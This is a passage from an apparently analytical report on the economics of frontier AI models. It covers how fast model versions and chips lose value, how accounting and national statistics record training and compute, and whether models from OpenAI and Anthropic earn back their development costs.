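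The chart suggests that a base model can support several generations of products, provided the developer keeps finding better ways to train it further. Kaplan (2026) makes the related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining scores leave out everything that reinforcement learning adds. Similar scores do not prove that OpenAI reused the same weights, however, and Sevilla and colleagues note signs that even GPT-5.2 has a different base model from GPT-5.

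The effect also appears outside OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models were equally good. The newer models were still better, though improvement from older to newer models was only about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier as a whole (plausible range 35–75%). The other half or so of the progress required better base models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

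Research knowledge, code and data keep their value longer than any one version of a model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next versions loses 39–50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single version. In the formula, a loss of 39–50% a year is a δ of about 4–6% a month, close to the slower of the two examples above.

The split of a development budget between a particular model version and lasting capability affects how much of the spending keeps its value, but no developer discloses it. If only the final training run belongs to the version, and that run takes a tenth of the budget, as it did for OpenAI's research compute in 2024, about half of the year's spending would still have value a year later. If the budget were split evenly, about 30% would. In both cases, a developer has to keep releasing models to benefit, because research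 knowledge earns nothing until the developer uses it in a product.

Customer habits can also prolong a model's life. A company that has tested a model inside its own systems has to repeat much of that work to switch to another, and Sevilla and colleagues describe business contracts as stickier than consumer use. But on OpenRouter, versions lost share inside the applications that already used them, so existing customers were switching. Customers may also be loyal to the supplier rather than the model. A business that moves from one Claude model to the next stays with Anthropic, but the old model still loses that income.

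### Are models among the fastest-depreciating assets?

A single version of a model depreciates quickly if depreciation has its usual economic meaning, the fall in an old asset's value compared with newer ones on sale at the same time. A falling share of revenue reflects this fall. Zhang and colleagues put the rate at four to eighteen times the rates now used for software, research and AI hardware.

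| Asset | Approximate loss of value in a year |
|---|---|
| Frontier model version, by share of revenue | 96% |
| Packaged software, official US rate | 55% |
| Capability carried into later models | 39–50% |
| AI chips, by improvement in newer chips | 28% |
| Business research, official US rates | 10–40% |
| Steel mills and rail tracks, over 40–45 years | 2–3% |
| Electric power structures, official US rate | 2% |

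The lifetimes for steel mills and rail come from an April article in Fortune (2026), which contrasted them with the five or six years over which the largest cloud companies write off AI hardware. The comparison with software is less certain than the others because the official depreciation rate for software may be too high, in which case the gap between software and a model version would be wider.

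Developers typically serve a version of a frontier model for sixteen months, so it passes the one-year test for a capital asset. However, it has almost none of its original share in the last four months, and it would fail if the test counted only the period in which it earns most of its share.

The claim is much weaker when applied to everything a developer builds. Capability that carries over loses value at rates similar to those of ordinary software, and a version's revenue can hold up for a year if the market grows fast enough. On OpenRouter, total revenue had to grow about twelvefold in a year to keep a typical frontier version's revenue roughly level. If a developer's market only doubled, that version's revenue would fall by more than 80%.

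## How do company accounts and national statistics record models and chips?

Companies rarely record the models they train as capital assets, even when the models last long enough to qualify. US companies normally record training spending as an expense of the current year and chip purchases as assets. National statistics tend to count both as investment.

### Expensing and capitalising

A company that expenses a cost charges all of it against profit at once, while a company that capitalises the cost records an asset and spreads the charge over the asset's service life.

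US accounting rules (ASC 730) require companies to expense research and development. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the rules, adopted this requirement in 1974 because the benefits of research are uncertain and hard to trace to particular spending. The requirement covers a developer's experiments, failed runs and researchers' pay.

Software can fall under another section, ASC 350-40, which covers programs that a company builds for its own use, including those that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Under the older version of this rule, a company expenses the early work of comparing options, capitalises coding and testing once managers have committed the money and expect to finish the project, and expenses maintenance after launch. Companies must also expense "training costs", but here the term means the cost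 of teaching staff to use the software, not of training a model.

The FASB amended ASC 350-40 in September 2025 for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, with early adoption allowed. The amendment removes the project stages. A company starts capitalising costs when managers have authorised and funded the project and the company will probably complete it and use the software as intended. A project fails that test while significant uncertainty remains, for example because coding and testing have not yet resolved doubts about novel or unproven features, or because the company is still substantially revising what the software must do.

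Neither version gives model training a category of its own. Frontier training appears to involve much the same uncertainty that the amendment describes, because developers train models to do things that earlier models could not, and they often learn how well a run has worked only near its end. A developer could still argue that a final run with a well-tested recipe resembles writing a program whose design is settled. How final runs are classified would matter less than it seems, though, because they used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the experiments that used most of the rest are research under any reading.

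### What developers do

Developers' published figures fit this reading. OpenAI counted its 2025 R&D spending as a cost in that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said in its annual reports that it capitalises only immaterial amounts of internal software.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives its industry code as packaged software. Anthropic records compute mostly as an expense, much as a software company records programmers' pay. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, found no substantial investment in compute in Anthropic's capital spending or on its balance sheet. Its capital spending was about $482 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense.

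*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) splits the half-year's costs into $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion is more than Anthropic's total compute expense, so it probably covers the whole research budget, including staff.

A developer that expenses its training costs records almost no value for its own model, however much the model earns. But if another company bought the developer, the buyer would have to record the same model as an asset at its estimated market value.

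### The international rule

Companies in most other large economies follow international standards or close equivalents. The relevant one, IAS 38, separates research, which a company always expenses, from development, which it must capitalise once it can show all of the following:

- it is technically feasible to complete the asset;
- the company intends to complete it and use or sell it;
- the company is able to use or sell it;
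- the asset will probably bring in money, and the company can explain how;
- the company has the resources to finish;
- the company can measure the cost reliably.

Under the international standard IAS 38, a company must capitalise development costs once they meet certain conditions, so two developers doing identical work could report different profits in New York and Paris. In practice, a frontier developer may be unable to show that a model is technically feasible until late in training. It may never be able to measure the model's development cost reliably, since much of its research serves several models at once. A company also can't go back and capitalise money it has already expensed, so earlier spending on a model that succeeds unexpectedly stays off the balance sheet. MiniMax and Z.ai, the Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong, report under rules with these conditions, and both include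 rented research compute in their R&D expenses.

### A $1 billion example

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion in one year creating a model. After the cost of serving customers, the model earns $900 million the next year and $300 million the year after.

| | Development year | First year on sale | Second year on sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings before development cost | $0 | $900 million | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
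| Profit, cost expensed at once | –$1 billion | $900 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| Profit, cost spread evenly over two years on sale | $0 | $400 million | –$200 million | $200 million |

The cash and the total profit are the same either way. Expensing produces a large loss in one year and large profits in the next two. Spreading the cost evenly keeps the outlay out of the profit figure at first, then produces a loss in the second year on sale, because half the charge falls after most customers have left. A schedule that followed the earnings would charge $750 million in the first year on sale and $250 million in the second, leaving profits of $150 million and $50 million.

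If a company spends the same amount on development every year, charging it all immediately and spreading it over several years soon give the same annual profit. When spending is growing, spreading it gives a higher profit. If OpenAI had spread each year's R&D evenly over that year and the next, its 2025 charge would have been half of that year's $19.18 billion plus half of 2024's $7.81 billion, or about $13.5 billion. Its reported costs would have been about $5.7 billion lower, though its cash spending would have been the same. No current rule would allow this, since much of the spending went on experiments that led to no product.

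This is why a loss at a fast-growing developer can't show on its own whether its models pay for themselves. The loss is also a weak argument for capitalising all R&D, because an investor who treats R&D as an asset has to choose a service life, and the evidence on how fast models lose value supports quite different lives for a single version and for the research behind it.

### Tax

US tax law is now closer to the first method. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the cost of research done in the United States, including software development, in the year they incur it. From 2022 to 2024 they had to spread that cost over five years, and they still have to spread the cost of research done abroad over fifteen. Congress made the change in a July 2025 law that added section 174A to the tax code. The same law lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment, including chips, in the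 first year if they acquired it after 19 January 2025.

A company can therefore write off a chip for tax at once and still spread its cost over six years in the accounts it shows investors. A developer that makes a loss gets no immediate tax saving from either deduction and can only carry the loss forward to reduce tax on later profits.

### National accounts

Statisticians who measure a country's output have a different reason to care whether training is an investment. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what each firm produces minus what it buys from other firms and uses up in production. Suppose a developer pays a domestic cloud company $600 million and its own staff $400 million to train a model it has not yet begun to sell. For simplicity, assume the cloud company buys nothing from other firms.

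If training is a current cost, the developer is counted as producing nothing and using up $600 million of services, so it contributes –$600 million to GDP. This cancels the cloud company's $600 million, and GDP does not change. If the model is an investment, statisticians value it at its cost of $1 billion. The developer then contributes $400 million and the cloud company $600 million, so GDP is $1 billion higher.

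The System of National Accounts is the international handbook for these calculations. Its 2008 edition began counting research as investment. The 2025 edition, which the United Nations Statistical Commission endorsed in March 2025, also treats data as a produced asset, usually valued at what it cost to collect and organise, and lists AI separately within computer software. The text a developer gathers and cleans can therefore be an asset, as well as the model trained on it. Countries are due to adopt the new edition around 2029 or 2030.

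The argument for counting such spending as investment is older than large language models. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), defined investment as any use of resources that reduces consumption now to increase it later, whether or not it produces a physical object. They therefore counted software, research, design, brands, staff training and organisational improvements. They estimated that official US figures for 2003 still left out as much as $800 billion of this investment and more than $3 trillion of accumulated capital. When they included it, output per worker grew faster, and growth in capital became the main reason for the increase.

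Their test fits development spending well, particularly the research that a company carries from one model to the next. The asset is hard to measure, however. Valuing a model at cost counts spending on failed experiments the same as spending on successful ones, and GDP does not deduct depreciation. Net domestic product does, and the 2025 handbook gives net measures more prominence. Statisticians would deduct about $550 million of the $1 billion model in its first year if they used the official US rate for packaged software, 55% a year, and $960 million if they used the 96% fall in a frontier version's market share.

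### Chips as assets

Under an exception in ASC 730, a company capitalises the chips it buys for training, because they have other uses when a training run ends. It counts only their depreciation as a research cost, while it uses them for research.

The $40,000 chip in the earlier example depreciates by about $6,667 a year if it has a six-year life and equal annual charges. If it spends half its time on training and half on answering customers, about $3,333 goes to R&D and the same amount to the cost of serving customers. If the developer cancels a training project, the depreciation is then charged to the chip's next use.

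The depreciation charge depends heavily on the service life a company picks. In their accounts for 2025, Alphabet used six years for servers and Microsoft used up to six. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. Meta, by contrast, lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years that month, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

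### The dispute over service lives

The best-known critic of these estimates is Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008. He argues that AI chips become obsolete in two or three years. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reports Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Depreciating the $40,000 chip over three years would double the annual charge to $13,333.

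Part of the reply is that old chips keep working. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that cloud companies retired three earlier generations of Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, for reasons other than failure. Critics often cite Meta's report of 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips. Just over half came from the chips or their memory, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year, but most of these interruptions needed only a restart. At a US supercomputing centre, technicians replaced 0.36% of A100 chips a year and 0.82% of H100s. These rates are rough because they rest on only six replaced cards, but they are far below 9%.

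Burry's case is mainly about obsolescence, though, and a chip that still runs may earn very little, so what customers pay for it is better evidence. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, reviewed rents for older chips in November and concluded that they weaken Burry's argument. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that month that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

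These rents come from a year when compute was scarce. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's short-term contracts cost considerably more than its multi-year ones. Customers who can't get new chips will pay high prices for old ones. Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, warns that one year's prices can be misleadingly high or low because shortages and gluts move them so much.

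Owners keep a chip running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of running it. If electricity costs about 11 cents an hour, as in the earlier example, a chip that rents for $1 an hour is worth keeping on even when new ones are several times faster. But if the data centre has no spare power, the owner has to compare what the old chip earns with what a new one would earn from the same electricity, which can justify removing the old chip years before it fails.

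### The shape of the decline

Zeoli thinks that how companies spread a chip's depreciation matters more than whether they spread it over three years or six. A chip earns most when it is new, but large cloud companies charge the same depreciation every year. On this view, their profit margins currently look too high, even if six years is a fair estimate of the chip's life.

The table shows this for the $40,000 chip. The last column uses Cottier and colleagues' assumption that a chip loses 28% of its value a year as better chips come out.

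| After | Book value, six-year life | Book value, three-year life | Value falling 28% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $33,300 | $26,700 | $28,800 |
| 2 years | $26,700 | $13,300 | $20,700 |
| 3 years | $20,000 | $0 | $14,900 |
| 4 years | $13,300 | $0 | $10,700 |
| 6 years | $0 | $0 | $5,600 |

On that assumption, a six-year depreciation schedule overstates the chip's value for the first four years, and a three-year schedule understates it throughout. The overstatement matters most for companies that are buying chips quickly, because most of their chips are new. In a shortage, however, the market price of an old chip can fall more slowly.

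A company whose chips have lost more value than its schedule assumed may have to write them down, but the US test is lenient. As Rajgopal explains, a company compares the recorded value of a group of assets with the total cash it expects from them, without discounting later cash. If the two-year-old chip, on the books at $26,700, will earn $7,000 a year for four more years, the total is $28,000 and there is no write-down. At 10% interest, those earnings are worth about $22,200 today. The international rules require discounting, so a company using them would write the chip down to that value, unless it could sell the chip for more.

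### Resale

The main reason to regard chips as a safer investment than a model is that a company can, in principle, sell them when it no longer needs them. But the market for used AI chips is thin, and owners often can't sell. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, three companies that rent out AI chips, forbid them to sell the servers pledged as collateral. CoreWeave's lenders assume that the servers' value falls evenly to zero over six years.

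Owners rarely move an installed rack, because it depends on the power, cooling and networking around it. Instead, they sell computing time on it. The first rental contract often covers the chip's best years, so its remaining value depends on what customers will pay when that contract ends. The owner will accept no less than what makes renting worthwhile compared with leaving the powered rack idle, and the customer will pay no more than it would cost to get the same computing time another way. The rent also depends on bargaining power. Microsoft, for example, accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and runs its own data centres.

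### Renting and the balance sheet

Most AI developers rent their chips, so the chips appear as assets in another company's accounts. If Amazon buys chips for $4 billion and sells Anthropic time on them, Amazon records the $4 billion as an asset and depreciates it, while Anthropic records only the bill for each period. A developer can therefore depend on billions of dollars of equipment while spending only $482 million on capital in half a year.

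How a company records rented computing depends on the contract. Under US lease rules, a company that controls particular machines for more than a year has to record the right to use them as an asset and the rent it still owes as a debt. If the provider decides which machines do the work, there is usually no lease, and the company records nothing in advance. Leases that have not begun also stay off the balance sheet. Companies disclose large commitments of both kinds in the notes to their accounts.

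Some of this capital will probably move onto Anthropic's own balance sheet. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners secure the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the capacity for $125.2 billion over five years. Once those leases begin, the lease rules would require Anthropic to record the debt.

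### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure. That is more than 1,800 times its capital spending in the first half of the year. Estimates based on the October prospectus were lower and depended on what they included. Forlini's was $542–567 billion, while Kahn's article, which included chip leases, gave a figure of up to $750 billion.

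EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is under contracts that Anthropic has a right to terminate or that will begin only if certain conditions are met. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76%, is the best available estimate of what Anthropic can't cancel, though Anthropic may owe a fee for terminating a contract, and some of the conditional contracts will become firm. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150–175 billion, not included in the total, under contracts that set no fixed dollar amount.

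An amendment on 10 November raised Anthropic's total compute commitments slightly, to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September, a little more than the company's annual sales at the third-quarter rate. About half of the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

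Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity. Compute under these contracts is a fixed cost, like the development cost F, although Anthropic can still decide each day whether to use it for training or to serve customers.

Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts.

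Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. If it arranges too little, customers go to competitors, and if it arranges too much, it may be unable to pay. In December 2025, he said that Anthropic plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times in ten.

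## Do frontier models earn back what they cost to develop?

OpenAI's operating costs exceeded its revenue by $20.92 billion in 2025, according to the audited accounts that Zitron published. A company can lose money every year while each of its models makes a profit, so this loss doesn't prove that OpenAI's models fail to earn back what they cost to develop.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei made this case in August 2025 to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. He suggested treating each model as a separate company. Dubach quotes his example in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (profit-and-loss accounts). A developer spends $100 million on a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the developer also spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion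 in 2025. In 2025 it is spending $10 billion on the model after that.

| Year | Revenue from the last model | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0 | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |
| 2026, if costs rise tenfold again | $20 billion | $100 billion | –$80 billion |
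| 2026, if costs stay level | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

The first three rows are Amodei's, and the last two continue his example. Each model earns twice what it cost, but the losses keep growing. "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," he said, as The Decoder reported. By the end of 2025, the developer in the example has lost a total of $8.9 billion, which one year of level spending would more than recover.

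### The general formula

Let F be the cost of developing the previous model. The model earns m times that cost one period later, after the cost of serving customers, and the next model costs g times as much to develop. The company's profit in that period is what the old model earns minus what the new one costs:

profit = mF – gF = F(m – g)

A model pays for itself if m is above 1, and the company makes a profit if m is above g. Amodei's example, with m at 2 and g at 10, falls between the two. (Strictly, m has to exceed 1 by enough to cover interest. If investors want 10% a year, a model that earns its money a year later needs an m of at least 1.1.)

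While m and g stay the same, the loss grows g-fold each period and remains constant relative to revenue. The developer in the example spends $5 for every dollar it takes in, in both 2024 and 2025. Investors have to cover the loss of F(g – m) every period, so this growth lasts only as long as they can afford it.

The same profit can be written as two parts:

F(m – g) = F(m – 1) – F(g – 1)

The first part, F(m – 1), is what the company would earn if it replaced each model with one that cost the same. The second, F(g – 1), is the extra it spends on making the next model bigger. In 2025 the example developer earns $1 billion on the first and spends $9 billion on the second.

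If g falls to 1 and m doesn't change, the second part is zero and the company keeps F(m – 1) every period. Spending doesn't have to level off, because the company takes in more than it spends whenever g is below m. Actual growth has also been slower than tenfold. OpenAI's R&D spending rose about 2.5-fold in 2025, so its models would have had to earn about 2.5 times their cost to cover it.

### What the argument assumes about m

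Amodei's example left out the cost of inference, which can turn a model's profit into a loss. He acknowledged the omission but said that including it wouldn't change the picture much. If a model's revenue is twice its development cost, the model pays for itself only when the gross margin is above 50%. At a margin of 30%, $200 million of revenue leaves $60 million to set against the $100 million development cost, so m is 0.6.

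On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Amodei gave a fuller example. A model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so the gross margin is 75% and m is 3. Meanwhile, the developer spends $10 billion on the next model, so it loses $7 billion overall. He called these "stylized numbers" and didn't present them as Anthropic's own.

The value of m also depends on which costs are counted. If the $100 million covers only the final training run, m is far too high, because final runs account for about 10–23% of research compute at the three companies with published estimates.

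m has to hold as F grows, so when a model costs ten times as much as the last one, customers have to pay ten times as much in total for it. Dubach regards this as one of the argument's two critical assumptions, along with each model reliably earning back about twice its cost. He also notes that the argument doesn't deal directly with open-weight models. If an open-weight model matches a $10 billion model after six months, the $10 billion model's developer may not have enough time to earn its money back. Frontier versions also lose their share of sales quickly to newer closed models, which increases that risk.

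### Epoch AI's test on GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues tried to determine whether GPT-5 had paid for itself. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so they counted all the company's revenue from the 127 days in late 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. That includes ChatGPT subscriptions and sales of older models such as GPT-4o.

| Item | Estimate | How they arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion | Monthly sales rising from $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion at the end of the year |
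| Inference compute and other computing costs | $4.3 billion | A reported 33% margin for the whole year, scaled to the period's revenue |
| Staff | $1.2 billion | 40% of pay and stock awards, the same as the share of compute that went to inference |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | Spending in 2024, scaled up with revenue |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion | Spending in 2024, raised by a factor of 1.6 to 2 |

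Revenue minus computing costs leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of around 30%. After its other costs, excluding R&D, OpenAI roughly broke even. This estimate leaves out OpenAI's agreement to pay Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, on the view that the payments divide profits between the two companies and are not a cost of running models. Including them would have pushed the result into a loss.

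They then compared the gross profit with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release. On that comparison, OpenAI had recovered about 40% of that R&D spending when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5, so m was about 0.4.

Sevilla and colleagues published the estimates in January 2026 and revised them in March, after new information and comments from people familiar with the matter. They raised their estimate of inference costs, which lowered the gross margin, and cut their estimate of marketing costs, which had included compute for ChatGPT's free users. To see how much their guesses mattered, they ran a simulation that drew each cost from a range of plausible values. The gross margin was between 25% and 45% in nine runs out of ten, and the operating margin before R&D was between –30% and 10%.

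Even at a 45% margin, gross profit would have been about $2.7 billion, well short of the estimated $5 billion in R&D. Excluding the cost of compute for free users would raise gross profit to about $4 billion, but that is generous because many of those users will later subscribe, and OpenAI has to serve them first. The R&D estimate was also probably too low, judging by the audited accounts.

The result depends more on how long GPT-5 is assumed to earn and which costs are counted than on the margin. GPT-5 would have repaid the $5 billion if it had kept earning at the same rate for about ten months instead of four. If only the final training run is counted, GPT-5 repaid its cost several times over, since it earned $2 billion and the run probably cost less than GPT-4.5's roughly $400 million. Amodei's claim that individual models are profitable is therefore probably true of GPT-5 on that basis,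 but probably false if the research behind it is included.

The method has other weaknesses. It credits GPT-5 with revenue from older models but omits the cost of the research behind them, which fell outside the four-month window. In the other direction, it omits what GPT-5 earned after December. Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

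### OpenAI's accounts

The audited accounts allow a similar test on the whole company, without having to assign research to one model.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| R&D | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
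| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

The 43% margin for 2025 is higher than Epoch AI's 30%, possibly because OpenAI records part of the compute for free users as marketing. (The company's net loss was much larger than its operating loss, at $38.53 billion, mostly because of a change in the estimated value of investors' convertible stakes.)

If each year's research earns its money in the following year, OpenAI's 2025 gross profit of $5.57 billion was the return on its 2024 R&D of $7.81 billion, so m was about 0.71. R&D grew by a factor (g) of about 2.46. The formula gives a loss of $13.6 billion, and adding $7.3 billion for marketing and administration gives the reported operating loss.

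On these figures, a little over half of the loss, $11.4 billion, came from spending more on R&D than the year before, which Amodei's argument can justify. OpenAI would have lost the remaining $9.5 billion even if it had kept R&D at the 2024 level and made the same sales. An m of 0.71 may be too low, since research from 2024 will also help to earn money after 2025, but a shorter lag between research and sales would make it lower still.

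OpenAI's losses are still growing in dollars but shrinking relative to sales. Its revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, or from 150% of revenue to 109% (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). These figures come from investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, and they exclude pay in company stock. Stock pay was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to a Chinese account of the Journal's report (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). Including it, OpenAI's operating loss was about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue.

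### Anthropic's quarterly results

Anthropic's prospectus reports "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), this ratio was a little under 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, so Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure than it earned in revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, the ratio was 2.08.

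| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | about $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | about 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating result | –$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | –$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | about –12% | 19% | 15% |

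Sacra gives the quarterly revenue. The other first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. Rijo notes that the interim accounts are unaudited. The adjusted margin excludes stock pay and donations. The donations included $2 billion in the third quarter for a programme that matches employees' charitable gifts.

Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to the $2 billion donation charge and its $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. The donations don't affect revenue per dollar of compute, so only the short-term compute could explain the fall from 2.08 to 1.72. Anthropic didn't publish how much more it paid for this compute than it would have under its multi-year contracts, but the premium would have to be roughly 50% to explain the whole fall. To keep the ratio at 2.08, Anthropic would have needed a compute bill of about $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion lower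 than the actual one, so the short-term compute would have cost about $3.3 billion at multi-year prices.

A premium that size is plausible in a shortage, but other factors also lowered the ratio. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back raises the ratio to 1.78 and lowers the premium needed to explain the rest of the drop to about 40%. The ratio isn't a gross margin because it covers all compute, including research. It would fall if Anthropic trained more, so a lower ratio doesn't show that serving customers has become less profitable.

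*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports TechCrunch's view that the fall is more likely to be temporary than lasting. Anthropic says it will replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. If the premium is the main cause of the fall, the ratio should then recover.

Anthropic's figures support Amodei's argument much better than OpenAI's do. Under the formula, if a company roughly breaks even while its development spending is rising, m must be close to g. Since g is then above 1, the company's models earn back more than they cost to develop. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, only 4% of revenue, while its R&D spending was growing very fast.

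A rough calculation gives the same result. In that half-year Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and, going by Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for R&D, about $7.3 billion of other costs, which left about $9 billion. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's R&D compute for the whole of 2025 at $4.1 billion, and Dina reports total staff costs of $489 million in the third quarter of that year. Even if all staff costs counted as R&D, development in 2025 cost around $6 billion, which Anthropic earned back in six months. The figures come from different sources and some of the revenue depended on research done in 2026, so m is uncertain, but only a large error would bring it below 1.

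The reason the two companies differ is less clear. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and Amodei says its margins are better as a result, while OpenAI provides much of its inference to free users. The periods being compared also differ. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI lost money serving GPT-4 on an older generation of Nvidia chips. He also said that compute now costs $10–15 million per megawatt of data centre capacity and that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. On those numbers, the gross margin would be at most 70–80%, which leaves a lot to spend on training.

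### Sales through cloud partners

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't directly comparable. Both sell some of their models through cloud companies such as Microsoft, which keep part of the price. Anthropic records the full amount the customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. US accounting rules allow both methods.

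Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, and the developer spends $60 on compute. The developer's profit is $20 under either method. Anthropic's method counts $100 of revenue, which gives $1.67 of revenue per dollar of compute and a 20% profit margin. The other method counts $80 of revenue, which gives $1.33 per dollar of compute and a 25% margin. If compute cost $120 instead, the developer would lose $40, which is 40% of revenue under Anthropic's method and 50% under the other.

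| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | –$10.9 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | –109% | 15% |
| Stock pay left out of the adjusted result | $2.6 billion | $1.1 billion |

Anthropic's lead in revenue is therefore smaller than it looks, by an amount that depends on how much each company sells through partners. The gap in profit, more than $13 billion in a single quarter, is a safer comparison because the method of counting revenue doesn't affect it.

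### Does leaving out training flatter the result?

In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company was profitable on inference and would be "very profitable" if it didn't pay for training (Willison, 2025). The 2025 accounts support the first claim, since revenue exceeded the cost of revenue by $5.57 billion. The second claim is doubtful. OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion if it had spent nothing on R&D, which costs much more than training alone. Epoch AI estimates that about $2.4 billion of stock awards went to staff outside R&D. Excluding those awards as well would turn the loss into a profit of about $0.7 billion, or 5% of revenue.

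Even for a company with better margins, profit before training costs is a poor guide to what its owners can keep. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested to Amodei that a developer that stopped training would make a profit for two months, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. If so, replacing the model is a regular expense of staying in business.

The two-part formula deals with most of this objection. F(m – 1) already subtracts the cost of a replacement model, so it measures what the company could keep while staying in business at its current scale. It is less clear whether the expansion, F(g – 1), is optional. If rivals each spend 2.5 times as much as last year, a developer that only repeats last year's spending will probably fall behind, and m will drop. Some of the spending that looks like investment in growth is then needed to keep existing customers. Better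 research methods would offset part of this, because the same budget buys a better model each year.

### Will spending ever level off?

Amodei expects g to fall because AI development can't take an ever larger share of output indefinitely. Compute is growing about threefold a year, while even his optimistic forecast has the economy growing 10–20% a year. He also argues that extra research spending has diminishing returns. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a company's compute lets it train a model only 1.4 times as large, and he thinks the money may be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

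He then described what a settled industry might look like. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for training. The other half serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a $50 billion profit. In the formula, F is $50 billion, m is 2 and g is 1.

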